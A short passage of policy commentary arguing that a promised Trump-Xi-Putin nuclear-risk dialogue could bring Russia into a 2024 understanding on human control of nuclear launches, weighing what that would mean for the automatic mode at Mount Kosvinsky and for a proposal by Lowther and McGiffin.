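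The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen is the obvious place to ask Russia to join the 2024 understanding. Russia could accept it without changing anything in the bunker at Mount Kosvinsky, as long as officers there gave the final order. If the commitment instead required a person to approve each launch after the attack had begun, Moscow would have to give up the automatic mode Khalin described, and Washington would have to give up the option Lowther and McGiffin propose.
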